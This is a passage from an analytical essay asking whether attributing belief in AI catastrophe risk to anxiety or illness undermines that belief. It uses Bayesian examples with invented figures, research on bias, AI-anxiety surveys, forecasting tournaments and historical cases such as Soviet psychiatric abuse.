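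Valentine's account of fear as an addiction describes someone who may well have no independent support for her belief in AI risk. This person treats her dread as a sign of how serious the danger is, so it is both the cause of her belief and her evidence for it. If the dread has nothing to do with AI, she has no evidence left. But if it only led her to open Bostrom's book, she still has the argument she found there. McBrayer holds that a cause that isn't also part of the evidence can't undercut a belief, though it can count against the belief if causes of that kind mostly produce false beliefs.

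Distress might also affect how she judges Bostrom's argument. If so, going over it again in the same state of mind wouldn't be an independent check, but she could ask a calmer person to look for mistakes. If that person finds none, she was lucky that her panic led her to a well-supported belief, but people can have good evidence that they were lucky. Korman imagines a teacher whose class list shows thirty students called Sam. The teacher should believe the list even though it would be a massive coincidence.

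### A worked example with invented figures

Distress may weaken someone's testimony without making it worthless, and an example with invented figures shows how much the degree of weakening matters. Suppose a hearer initially thinks a new technology has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. She can picture this as 1,000 technologies, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe.

A calm speaker raises the alarm with probability 0.5 if there is danger and 0.05 if there isn't. Over the 1,000 technologies, he raises 50 true alarms and 45 false ones. When he raises the alarm, the chance of danger is therefore 50 in 95, or about 53 percent. His alarm is ten times as probable if the danger is real as if it isn't, and this number is called the likelihood ratio. It gives a quicker way to reach the same answer:

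odds of danger after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The hearer's starting odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying by 10 makes them 10 to 9, which is again about 53 percent.

An anxious speaker raises the alarm with probability 0.9 when there is danger and 0.6 when there isn't. He raises 90 true alarms and 540 false ones, so when he raises the alarm, the chance of danger is still only about 14 percent. The table adds a speaker who is equally likely to raise the alarm either way, and one who is more likely to raise it when there is no danger, like the gauge with its float fitted backwards.

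| Speaker (figures invented) | Chance of alarm if dangerous | Chance of alarm if safe | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | about 53% |
| Anxious | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | about 14% |
| Alarmed regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |
| Backwards | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | about 5% |

If the speaker would have been alarmed regardless, the hearer ends up at 10 percent, where she began. Complete debunking cancels the testimony but does not show that the technology is safe. A hearer who mistook the speaker for a calm one went up to 53 percent and now has to return to 10. That drop can easily feel like evidence of safety, but it only reverses an increase she should never have made.

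Despite his false alarms, the anxious speaker is useful because he overlooks only 10 of the 100 dangerous technologies, while the calm speaker overlooks 50. If the anxious speaker examines a technology and isn't worried, the chance that it is dangerous falls below 3 percent. If the calm speaker isn't worried, it falls only to between 5 and 6 percent.

A hearer often can't tell whether a speaker is calm or anxious. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a seemingly calm speaker is actually anxious. After he raises the alarm, her estimate of the danger is about 36 percent instead of 53. If she thinks he is equally likely to be calm or anxious, it is about 19 percent. Even a slight suspicion greatly weakens his warning, because an anxious speaker raises so many false alarms. An insinuation about someone's mental health can therefore discredit their testimony even among people who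 only half believe the insinuation, which is a good reason to ask what evidence supports it.

### Witnesses who depend on one another

Now suppose that three anxious speakers raise the alarm independently, meaning that once we fix whether the technology is dangerous, one speaker's alarm doesn't make another's any more likely. Their likelihood ratios multiply, giving 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 3.375. The odds of danger rise from 1:9 to 3.375:9, a probability of about 27 percent. But if two of the speakers would repeat the third whether he was right or wrong, their alarms add no evidence, and the hearer should stay at about 14 percent.

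Most real witnesses are somewhere in between. Suppose that after the first alarm, each of the other two speakers checks a little but also tends to go along with the group. Each joins in with probability 0.95 if there is danger and 0.8 if there isn't. The three alarms together then bring the hearer's probability of danger to about 19 percent.

Witnesses who have never met can also lack independence, because they may share a source. Three people who watched the same frightening documentary may raise the same alarm because of it, and if the documentary was wrong, all three probably are too. A critic who traces AI risk belief to a shared source of distress therefore questions the believers' independence as well as their reliability.

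Calm witnesses need the same scrutiny. Three independent calm speakers would raise the hearer's confidence from 10 percent to about 99 percent. Few people would want to be that sure of anything on the word of three strangers, and the mistake is probably the assumption that the speakers are independent. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings aren't wholly separate evidence because they share an argument, and sceptics who doubt the danger because LeCun does are equally dependent on him.

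### Deciding who is biased

Before a hearer can discount what an anxious speaker says, she has to know that he is anxious and that the anxiety distorts his judgement. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, argues that people are bad at making such judgements about those who disagree with them. By bias he means a tendency to judge some question inaccurately or unreasonably, which gives us reason to trust the biased person less on that question. He examines four ways of trying to establish that someone is biased.

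He rejects one of them, dogmatic dismissal, which resembles Bulverism. For example, a critic who is sure that AI is safe infers that an intelligent, well-informed engineer who disagrees must be biased. Anyone could use this method to dismiss any opponent, even one who knew far more than they did. The critic would also be arguing in a circle if he inferred the engineer's anxiety from her alarm and then used the anxiety to explain the alarm away.

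Ballantyne allows that people can sometimes infer bias from a refusal to accept overwhelming evidence. For example, members of the Flat Earth Society have seen photographs of the earth from space and still think it is flat. But he doubts that the evidence is overwhelming in most of the disputes people care about, and it doesn't seem to be in Hinton and LeCun's disagreement about AI.

A more promising method is to identify something that usually distorts people's judgement. If a man at a school music contest insists that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and he turns out to be Aksel's father, it is reasonable to discount his opinion. But suppose he also judges such contests professionally and has trained himself not to favour his own students. Ballantyne calls this an enlightening factor, something that tends to counteract the bias, and he thinks people seldom look for such factors in their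 opponents. For example, an engineer who knows she is prone to anxiety may routinely ask calmer colleagues to check her forecasts.

The remaining method is to conclude that the other person must be biased because you are not. The philosopher Richard Fumerton admits to reasoning this way about some of his colleagues, and says he risks sounding like "a bit of a jerk". Ballantyne thinks most people do the same less candidly. He cites research on the bias blind spot, people's tendency to see much more bias in others than in themselves. They judge others by their behaviour but themselves by introspection, which doesn't reveal most biases. They also assume that they see things as they are, so they suspect that any well-informed person who disagrees is biased. In one experiment, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq attributed more self-interest to him than students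 who supported it did.

Ballantyne compares this to flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet. The pilot knows that a shortage of oxygen can impair her judgement while leaving her feeling clear-headed. Rechecking her fuel calculation won't reassure her, since it would seem correct whether or not she was impaired, so she needs an oxygen detector. In experiments that the physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues described in 1919, two scientists sat in a steel chamber at low pressure until onlookers saw them turn blue and shake, and let the air back in. At that moment, one of the scientists indignantly wrote "some bastard has turned tap" in barely legible handwriting.

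A critic of AI risk belief can't rule out bias in himself by looking inward either. He may own shares in AI companies, or find it comforting to think that the people who frighten him are ill, without feeling biased. If the bias he attributes to his opponents also applies to him, the argument discredits both sides, as Ballantyne points out.

His bias may also have affected the diagnosis. Ballantyne notes that people tend to explain others' behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. Someone who sees a cyclist crash may think him reckless, when he was late for an appointment and took a corner too fast. Someone who sees a researcher in tears may decide she has an anxious temperament without asking what she learned at work that day. All this applies equally to a believer who says LeCun is in denial.

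Ballantyne thinks people can still discount biased witnesses in easy cases, such as Aksel's father or climate researchers paid by the oil industry. In harder cases, he thinks people should usually become less confident in their own views, because they can't explain away the disagreement as bias. A critic who has no good evidence that bias explains Hinton's alarm should therefore give it some weight, and a believer should likewise give some weight to LeCun's lack of alarm.

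### Arguments that a hearer can check

A speaker's bias matters less when the hearer can check what he says. In McBrayer's urn example, someone may have good reason to think her marble is white, but once she opens her hand and sees that it is black, the proportion of white marbles in the urn no longer matters much.

The anxious speaker's alarm was weak evidence because he so often raises it when nothing is wrong. Suppose he now shouts that the building is on fire and points to smoke in the corridor. His anxiety can't have caused the smoke. Once the hearer sees it, she should consider how often smoke like that comes from a fire, which doesn't depend on his record of false alarms. Similarly, if she can follow an argument's reasoning and confirm its premises, his anxiety gives her no reason to doubt it.

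His anxiety does give her a reason to ask what he has left out. Ballantyne mentions a juror who knows that a lawyer will look for experts who favour her side. The juror may give an expert's testimony less weight because of how the lawyer chose him, without suspecting the expert of any psychological bias. An anxious person can be completely honest and still select evidence just as unfairly, if frightening results are the ones he notices and remembers.

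Suppose, again with invented figures, that researchers have run ten independent tests for a dangerous tendency in AI systems. Each test detects the tendency with probability 0.5 if the systems are dangerous and 0.2 if they are safe. A hearer who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the systems are dangerous learns from an anxious speaker that three tests detected the tendency, and she confirms that the reports are accurate. If those were the only tests, she should raise her estimate to about 63 percent. But if the other seven found nothing, the ten results together should lower it to about 6 percent. The speaker's true reports would then have moved her a long way in the wrong direction if she didn't know about the other tests. A sceptic who described only those seven would have misled her too, by lowering her estimate to below half a percent.

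The case for AI risk concludes that there is a substantial chance of catastrophe, and facts the speaker leaves out could make that chance larger or smaller. In a strict proof, by contrast, no additional fact can make the conclusion false if the premises are true. A listener who suspects the speaker of bias should therefore find out what a well-informed opponent would add, and weigh that along with the argument. If she looks carefully and finds that he left out nothing important, his anxiety is no reason to give the argument less weight.

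## Evidence on whether distress produces the belief

Researchers could test whether distress produces AI risk belief by repeatedly measuring people's general distress and how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, to see which changes first. No published study seems to have done this. Psychologists have written a good deal about "AI anxiety" in the past few years, but they mostly mean fear of losing a job or having to learn unfamiliar software.

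### What researchers have measured

In the largest recent survey, *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025) gave adults in Germany a questionnaire on AI anxiety and standard ones on anxiety and depression. Jin, Wu and Jin (2026) used the same AI questionnaire and one on depression in *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students*. Uğur and Dursun (2025) combined questions from several older questionnaires about technology in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*. Two surveys of health care students, *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education* and *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence*, looked at neuroticism, a tendency to feel worry and other unpleasant emotions easily.

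| Survey | People | What it asked about AI | Connection with distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hajek and colleagues | 3,270 adults in Germany, January 2025 | Learning to use it, jobs, loss of control, humanlike robots | r = 0.34 with anxiety symptoms, 0.32 with depressive symptoms |
| Jin and colleagues | 1,610 students in China, November 2025 | The same | Fatigue went with fear of falling behind in AI |
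| Uğur and Dursun | 1,151 adults, July to October 2024 | Jobs, surveillance, misuse, machines dominating people | No measure of general distress |
| *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education* | Medical students in China | Its effects on medicine, including data privacy and security | Each extra point of neuroticism went with 0.05 more concern about privacy and security |
| *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence* | Nursing students in Saudi Arabia | General attitudes | More neurotic students had more negative attitudes |

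None of these surveys asked people how likely they thought human extinction was.

The German figures show a moderate correlation between symptoms of anxiety and AI anxiety. A correlation (r) is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other, so symptoms of anxiety account statistically for about 12 percent of the variation in German respondents' AI anxiety.

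AI anxiety in this sense has little to do with AI risk belief. People rate their agreement with the questionnaire's 21 statements from 1 to 7, and eight of the statements are about learning to use AI or keeping up with it. Only two are close to a fear of catastrophe: that AI could get out of control and malfunction, and that it could lead to robots acting independently. An engineer who expects AI to kill everyone might rate those two 7 and the other nineteen 1, for a total of 33, less than half the German average of 69.6.

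Another problem is that 18 of the 21 statements begin with "I am afraid". A generally fearful person may agree with such a statement however it ends. Part of the correlation may therefore come from measuring the same fearfulness twice, and that part would not be evidence of what anxious people expect AI to do.

Uğur and Dursun came closer to measuring AI risk belief by asking three questions about machines acting on their own or dominating people, but they left the answers out of their analysis of what predicts AI anxiety. One of the strongest predictors they found was "technoparanoia", which here means worry about surveillance, control and misuse of technology rather than a clinical condition. They conclude that psychological dispositions drive AI anxiety more than age or sex does. But the dispositions they tested are attitudes to AI and technology, and people who worry about the misuse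 of AI can be expected to feel uneasy about it.

The research on neuroticism also doesn't show whether distress produces belief in AI risk. The nursing survey mentions fear of unemployment when explaining its result. *Attitudes towards AI* cites an experiment in which neurotic people found a lifelike android eerier than other people did, but a reaction to a robot in the room is not a prediction about what AI will do.

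Psychiatrists have begun to consider fear of extinction separately. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a review of the research, gives "existential and catastrophic anxiety about the future" its own category. Jo suggests that catastrophic habits of thought, a low tolerance of uncertainty and warnings from prominent experts may all reinforce this distress. But Jo says AI anxiety is not an established diagnosis and the evidence of a causal link between it and psychiatric symptoms is limited. Jo presents the same 21-statement questionnaire as the representative one, so clinicians who use it will learn very little about the existential category.

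Jo advises clinicians to work out whether a patient's fear is out of proportion to the actual threat. They can ask about the patient's occupation and employer if the fear is of unemployment, but to judge a fear of extinction they would have to know how dangerous AI is, which believers and critics dispute. A psychiatrist can establish that a patient has stopped sleeping or no longer leaves the house without taking a side in that dispute, but would have to take one to call the belief itself excessive.

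*Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) includes better questions. People rate "I fear artificial intelligence" and "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind" separately, from 1 to 10. A researcher could use the two answers to identify people who fear AI but don't expect it to destroy humankind, and people who expect that but aren't afraid. The word "will" is a flaw, though, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15 percent believes in AI risk but should disagree that AI *will* destroy humankind.

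Asking for a probability would avoid this. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* is about how likely the public thinks extinction is, so researchers are already studying the belief itself. Adding a standard anxiety questionnaire to such a survey would cost little and would at least show whether distressed people give higher probabilities.

### Three explanations of one correlation

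If they did, there would still be three possible explanations. Distress might have raised their estimates, as critics suppose. The estimates might have caused the distress, since anyone who thinks their children may not grow up is likely to sleep badly. Or something else might have caused both. In the German survey, average AI anxiety was especially high among divorced and widowed people. A widower may be depressed because he is alone, and nervous about AI because his wife used to handle anything new on the computer. Both his depression and his AI anxiety would rise, although neither had caused the other.

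Jin and colleagues give reasons to expect influence in both directions. Keeping up with new AI tools may exhaust students until they become depressed, but students who are already depressed may also find the tools more threatening. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues that followed people over time and found that depression predicted later dependence on AI, but not the reverse. Following people over time is the right way to study the question, but this study measured dependence on AI rather than fear of it, and people can rely on a chatbot without being afraid of it.

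Jin and colleagues also tried to infer the direction of influence from their own survey, although they questioned each student only once. They resampled the data 10,000 times, and each time a program drew the arrows between symptoms that best fitted the data. Fatigue and the fear of falling behind in AI were connected in 90 percent of the resulting diagrams, but the arrow ran from fatigue to the fear only about 55 percent of the time, which is little better than chance. For trouble concentrating and fear of humanlike AI, the figure was 63 percent. Jin and colleagues rightly call these directions "potential". Even a clear result would have been about students' fear of falling behind, which may be justified when a student is tired.

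*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the Saudi public on a subject that sounds much closer to extinction risk. It also measured people only once, so it can't show whether their anxiety came before or after their opinions of AI.

Researchers also have to allow for who ends up in a study. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 100 believe in AI risk, and 20 percent of believers and nonbelievers alike are anxious. Half of the anxious believers join an online forum about AI risk, but only a tenth of the calm ones do, so the forum has 10 anxious members and 8 calm ones. A researcher who surveyed the forum would find that 56 percent of believers were anxious, almost three times the rate in the town, even though anxiety and the belief are unrelated in the town as a whole.

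In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and the other for people who feel addicted to chatbots. They used a program to label emotions in the text and found that fear was concentrated in posts about control and technical risk. Fear is to be expected on a forum about danger, and the posts don't show how anxious the writers were before they heard about AI risk. The sample also leaves out people who hold the belief but never post about it.

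Selection can also make believers look healthier than they are. If the most distressed employees of AI safety organisations burn out and leave, those who remain to be surveyed will be calmer than believers in general.

### A study that could tell them apart

A better study would start with several thousand people who had no firm opinion about AI. Every three months for two or three years, researchers would ask them about their anxiety and depression, how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction this century, and what they had read or heard about it. If distress produces the belief, a person's anxiety should tend to rise first and their estimate of the risk some months later. If the belief produces distress, the order should be reversed.

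Timing alone could mislead, because one event can affect both measures at different speeds. Someone who loses his job to a chatbot may become anxious that week but revise his opinion of AI only after months of reading about it, which would make it look as though anxiety had changed his mind.

To test whether distress produces AI risk belief, researchers could recruit people who have both the belief and an anxiety disorder, and randomly assign them to treatment immediately or six months later. Therapists would work on sleep, panic and everyday worry without discussing whether AI is dangerous, since that discussion might talk patients out of the belief. Random assignment would make the two groups similar in other respects. If the treated group's average estimate of the risk fell from 20 percent to 15 while the waiting group's stayed at 20, distress had probably been adding about 5 percentage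 points. The treated patients would still hold the belief, so distress would explain part of its strength but not why they held it at all.

Even if treatment had no effect on the estimates, distress might have started the belief years earlier. Researchers would therefore also need the long study to observe people as they first adopt the belief.

The researchers would also have to check whether calmer people judge AI risk more accurately. Relief from anxiety might correct an exaggerated estimate, or it might make someone pay less attention to a real danger. They could ask both groups to predict outcomes that would be known within the year, such as the results of particular safety tests, and compare their accuracy.

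One of Valentine's readers proposed a simpler experiment, in which one group would work on a research problem in "doom mode" and another in "sober mode", to see which made more progress. That would test Valentine's advice to calm down before working on AI risk, but it wouldn't show where the belief comes from, because frightened people may do poor research on a danger they have estimated correctly.

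### What believers say came first

Until somebody carries out such a study, the most direct evidence is what believers say about themselves. One reader responded to Valentine's account of fear as an addiction with a poll asking whether the description matched people's own experience. Each answer was a separate comment, and readers voted by marking their agreement with one. Such a poll can show that the experience exists, but not how common it is among believers, because readers chose whether to take part and the post drove some of them away. One reader wrote that it made them feel awful and helpless and that they had only skimmed it.

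The poll question was also too broad to show what caused the belief. One voter might have used thoughts of AI to escape an old grief, and another might have become frightened after reading technical papers and then been unable to stop thinking about them. Both could answer yes, but only the first answer would support the claim that distress came before the belief. Voters would also have needed to say how dangerous they thought AI was, when they first thought so, and when their distress began.

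Some people do describe distress that came first. Another of Valentine's readers had joined the community during a vulnerable period and suffered "major clinical distress fixated around many of the ideas encountered here". This reader didn't blame the community, but thought its ideas could trigger a psychotic breakdown in someone already in agony. The account shows how existing distress can come to focus on AI. The reader didn't say whether the distress changed their opinion of how dangerous AI was.

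A psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety describes cases in which distress came before the belief and cases in which it came after. Bella was an anxious person before she took an interest in the subject, and she became more anxious when she learned that nobody knew for certain how to make advanced AI safe. Her own therapist treated the fear as irrational, which made it worse because she felt that even he didn't understand her. Dmitry, a student, came to believe that AI safety was the most important thing in his life. He thought about nothing else and worked harder than he ever had, until he burned out and became depressed.

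Francesca, a computer scientist, finds the arguments for extinction risk solid and worries about the risk, but she sometimes doubts that it is serious because some leading scientists regard people like her as odd. The psychotherapist has altered the details of all these cases to protect patients, and sees only people who want help, so the cases can't show whether distress more often comes before the belief or after it.

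A man who works on AI safety gives a fuller account. At 21 he read a well-known essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing that AI would probably kill everyone. He spent nearly a year burned out, weeping at night as he imagined machines taking the people he loved. At 24 he is much calmer, but he still takes the risk seriously and intends to keep working to reduce it. In his case, he encountered the argument before he became terrified, and he kept the belief after the terror faded. He also says he has always had a low threshold for fear and existential dread, which may have made him readier to accept the essay's conclusion. To test this, an interviewer would have to ask whether his less fearful friends also read the essay and what they thought of it.

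Other people have become calmer without giving up their concern. One reader admitted to spending a lot of time brooding over AI strategy as a form of escapism, and said that learning to stop was an important step towards making progress on the problem. This fits Valentine's description of the habit, but the reader continued to treat the problem as real after stopping.

All these accounts are less reliable because they depend on memory. A believer has a motive to remember encountering the evidence before feeling distressed, and someone who has left the movement may find it easier to remember having been unhappy all along. Diaries and messages written at the time would be better evidence.

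### Whether believers change their forecasts

Some critics say that distress would produce the belief whatever the facts were. If they are right, news about AI shouldn't change the belief much, or should change it only towards greater alarm.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published enough dated forecasts for a rough check of whether its views respond to evidence. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. That December, the group released a new model that predicted programming would be fully automated about three years later than its earlier model had, mainly because the forecasters now thought AI would speed up research less before that point. In April 2026 they moved their dates earlier. They gave technical reasons that outsiders could dispute, and people whose fear did not respond to evidence would have had little reason to announce that they had more time.

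These revisions are only partial evidence about belief in catastrophe because, like Valentine's 2028 test, they concern when powerful AI will arrive, not how dangerous it will be. A forecaster might even find it easier to stay sure of catastrophe by changing the date, as preachers have done when the world did not end on the day they predicted. Fear can also rise and fall with the news, so a frightened forecaster might bring his dates forward after each impressive product launch and push them back in quiet months.

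It would be more informative to know whether believers revise their estimate of how likely powerful AI would be to cause a catastrophe if it arrived. Yoshua Bengio, for example, has grown more optimistic, but he is only one person.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran an adversarial collaboration on AI catastrophe, a project in which people on opposite sides of a dispute try to find out together why they disagree. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical. The worried participants were specialists whom the organisers found largely through effective altruism, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Over eight weeks they read material from both sides, discussed it and looked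 for questions whose answers would change their minds.

At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.1 percent. By the end, the medians were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Each had moved towards the other by about a fifth of its original value, but the worried group's was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

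The organisers found that neither ignorance of the other side's arguments nor disagreement about the next few years explained much of the gap. The most useful question they identified was whether independent testers would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They estimated that learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap.

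The groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years was 30 percent, compared with 40 percent for the worried group. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how quickly the world can change, and the sceptics expected dangerous developments to take far longer.

The organisers didn't measure anyone's anxiety, so distress may have influenced some of the worried participants. But the sceptics' estimates were just as hard to shift during weeks of criticism, so unless the sceptics were also distressed, a belief can persist without distress to protect it. Someone who attributes the worried group's persistence to past emotional pain still has to explain the sceptics' persistence. Different assumptions about the pace of change would explain both.

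The project had only 22 participants, and the two sides were recruited in different ways, so we can't infer from it how believers in general respond to criticism. It also took place before today's AI systems existed, and some participants may have changed their minds since.

The institute later checked the short-term predictions from a separate, larger tournament it had held in 2022. Both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and the specialists 8.6 percent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and how much existential risk they forecast. If distress had generally damaged the worried participants' judgement, their short-term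 predictions should have been worse than other participants'. Distress could still have distorted their estimates of extinction, which can't be checked against results in the same way.

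## How well the charge of illness or panic has tracked false alarms

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AI will cause human extinction, but older warnings about technology have had time to prove right or wrong, and critics often cite the ones that proved wrong. Calling a believer hysterical or ill would be useful evidence against a warning if people had mostly said this of those who raised false alarms, and seldom of those who turned out to be right.

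### A century of predicted collapses

Ben Landau-Taylor makes the best historical case for the critics in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 essay in Palladium. He dates the popular fear that technology will destroy civilisation to the years after the First World War. Trains, mass production and electric light had transformed city life from the 1860s without causing such fear, and the public took little notice when intellectuals worried that coal would run out. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, who had twice been Britain's prime minister, predicted that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. European civilisation survived the Second World War, which killed about 7 percent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century.

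Since then, the public has expected the end to come from nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution, nuclear winter (soot from burning cities blocking the sun), global warming and now AI. Landau-Taylor thinks most of these fears developed in the same way. Scholars describe a process that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some then argue, from weaker assumptions, that it could happen within a decade or two. He attributes their conviction partly to ideology and "psychological pressures". Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the caveats. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument.

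Landau-Taylor is more helpful than critics who simply call believers hysterical, because he identifies the step that psychology is supposed to explain, from "possible in principle" to "soon". Readers can look for that step in any argument about AI. He finds it in a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on when AI might transform the world. To simplify her analysis, she assumed a path of development that she called relatively unrealistic. Researchers in every field simplify, so this isn't a sign of distress, but it is fair to ask how much her dates depend on the assumption.

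Landau-Taylor also concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately from the general pattern. He accepts that technology keeps becoming more destructive, and that we are therefore surely closer to a real catastrophe than people were in 1918. He asks for an argument with no missing steps, which would be a reasonable request even if no earlier alarm had failed.

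### A panic that investigators explained

A psychological or social explanation of a widespread fear sometimes proves right. In 1983 a mother in Manhattan Beach, California, told the police that a teacher at the McMartin preschool had molested her son. Interviewers then questioned hundreds of children, some of whom described satanic rituals and secret tunnels. Similar accusations spread across the United States, and many adults in therapy came to believe they had recovered memories of such abuse. The McMartin prosecutions ended in 1990 without a conviction.

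The psychologist Gail Goodman and her colleagues later surveyed thousands of therapists, police departments, prosecutors and social workers, who had dealt with more than 12,000 accusations of ritual abuse. In results made public in 1994, she reported no clear corroborating evidence of an organised satanic cult that abused children. She also found a few abusers, acting alone or in pairs, who had used satanic trappings to frighten their victims.

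In 1998 the psychologist Sena Garven and her colleagues tested how children could have come to say such things. They had a stranger visit young children and read them a story. A week later they asked some children misleading questions about him. With the others, they also used techniques from the McMartin interviews, such as praising a child for accusing him or saying that other children had already told. Within about five minutes, the second group was agreeing with nearly 60 percent of the false accusations, compared with 17 percent for the first.

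The people who called the child abuse accusations a panic were right. Investigators looked for traces that the crimes should have left and didn't find them, and experiments showed that the interview methods could produce accusations when nothing had happened. A debunking argument needs evidence of the second kind, and critics of AI risk belief have no comparable experiment. They also can't look for traces of a predicted catastrophe. The panic explanation didn't require the parents or children to be ill, since ordinary people gave false answers under pressure. Anyone who had dismissed every accusation as panic would have missed the few real abusers.

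### Soviet dissidents and "reform delusions"

Soviet doctors declared the biologist Zhores Medvedev ill after he had already been proved right on his main subject. In 1962 he wrote a history of how Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, came to dominate Soviet biology with Stalin's support. The Academy of Sciences investigated Lysenko in 1965 and concluded that he had committed fraud and mismanagement (Gordin 2019, *Zhores Medvedev and the Battle for Truth in Soviet Science*). Medvedev then published his history abroad, which enraged Lysenko's remaining allies.

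On 29 May 1970, policemen and two psychiatrists came to Medvedev's flat, and the police twisted his arms behind his back and took him to a mental hospital in Kaluga. The underground journal A Chronicle of Current Events recorded the affair in *Medvedev in Psychiatric Hospital, June 1970 (14.3)* (1970). The head doctor admitted that he had begun to doubt Medvedev's mental health after reading fragments of his manuscripts. Another psychiatrist had secretly watched him while he talked to a local official about finding a job. Two days after his arrest, a commission found "no obvious deviations from the mental norm" but kept him in hospital because of "abnormal nervousness", though a healthy man might well be nervous after the police had dragged him away from his wife and children.

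According to Shelf Awareness' *Obituary Note* (2018), the doctors diagnosed Medvedev with "incipient schizophrenia" and "paranoid delusions of reforming society". The novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn protested that they had treated his varied gifts as a split personality and his sensitivity to injustice as poor adaptation to society. Leading scientists also protested, and the hospital released Medvedev on 17 June.

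The theory behind many such diagnoses came from Andrei Snezhnevsky, the dominant figure in Moscow psychiatry. He described "sluggish schizophrenia", a slow form of the illness in which patients could live almost normally. Its symptoms could include "reform delusions", "struggle for the truth" and perseverance (van Voren, 2011, *Psychiatry as a Tool of Repression Against Dissidents in the USSR*). In 1987 the psychiatrist Marat Vartanyan told a Soviet newspaper that such a patient might seem healthy, and even be cleverer than you, until you mentioned his favourite subject. A doctor who follows this description has only the patient's opinion as evidence of illness, so he reasons in a circle if he then uses the illness to dismiss the opinion, as Ballantyne's dogmatic critic does.

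In one earlier case, Soviet authorities held Konstantin Päts in a psychiatric hospital in Kazan, where his doctors counted his repeated claim to be the president of Estonia as a symptom. He had been president until the Soviet Union took over the country in 1940.

Van Voren (2016), in *Ending political abuse of psychiatry*, points out that declaring a dissenter ill spared the Soviet authorities having to answer him. Hospitalisation also had no fixed end, so they could hold him for as long as he kept his views. But van Voren thinks most Soviet psychiatrists, who had no contact with colleagues abroad, sincerely believed that opponents of the regime were ill. People who diagnose their opponents can therefore be sincere but badly wrong.

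Outsiders eventually checked the Soviet diagnoses. In a World Health Organization study, a computer program reclassified schizophrenia cases from Moscow as non-psychotic far more often than cases from any other country. Human rights groups and others suspected that the state had hospitalised people for their politics, and in 1989 an American delegation examined some of these people. *Historic Visit Documented Abuses, Led to Psychiatric System Reform* (Psychiatric News, 2010) gives the results. The delegation had a list of 33 patients, but the authorities released 17 of them before or during the visit. Of the 16 still in hospital, nine had severe psychotic disorders and five had no mental illness. The delegation also examined 12 people who had left hospital earlier and found no past or present disorder in nine of them.

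These figures don't measure how often Soviet psychiatrists misdiagnosed dissidents in general, because the delegation began with suspicious cases. They show that some of the patients were ill. But a psychotic man's complaint about the government might still have been accurate, and treating his psychosis would not reveal whether it was. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Continue, Americans Say* also reports a statement by the delegation's scientific director that a substantial number of people arrested for political activity had been diagnosed on the basis of "anti-Soviet thoughts", although they were neither confused nor illogical.

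Medvedev later raised an alarm that even his allies doubted. By 1977 he was living in London, and he mentioned in a book that an explosion at a nuclear waste store had spread radioactive debris across the Urals in 1957. Western experts thought they would have heard of such a disaster, though they didn't call him mad. In response, he found traces of it in published Soviet research, and the Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989. Both of his vindicated claims were about events that had already happened, so they aren't evidence of how often predictions of catastrophe come true. But his case shows that doctors can diagnose a man as deluded about a subject he understands better than they do.

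### Rachel Carson and Greta Thunberg

A person whom a writer calls hysterical keeps her liberty and can reply in print. Most insults about AI risk belief are no closer than that to what happened in Kaluga, but an insult can still mislead the public about a warning.

In 1962 the biologist Rachel Carson argued in *Silent Spring* that careless spraying of long-lasting pesticides such as DDT was killing wildlife and might be harming people. *Time* magazine called her book "hysterically overemphatic". Robert White-Stevens, a chemist at the pesticide maker American Cyanamid, called her "a fanatic defender of the cult of the balance of nature". Her critics also had a real argument, that pesticides protected crops and prevented malaria, and Carson agreed that people should sometimes use them.

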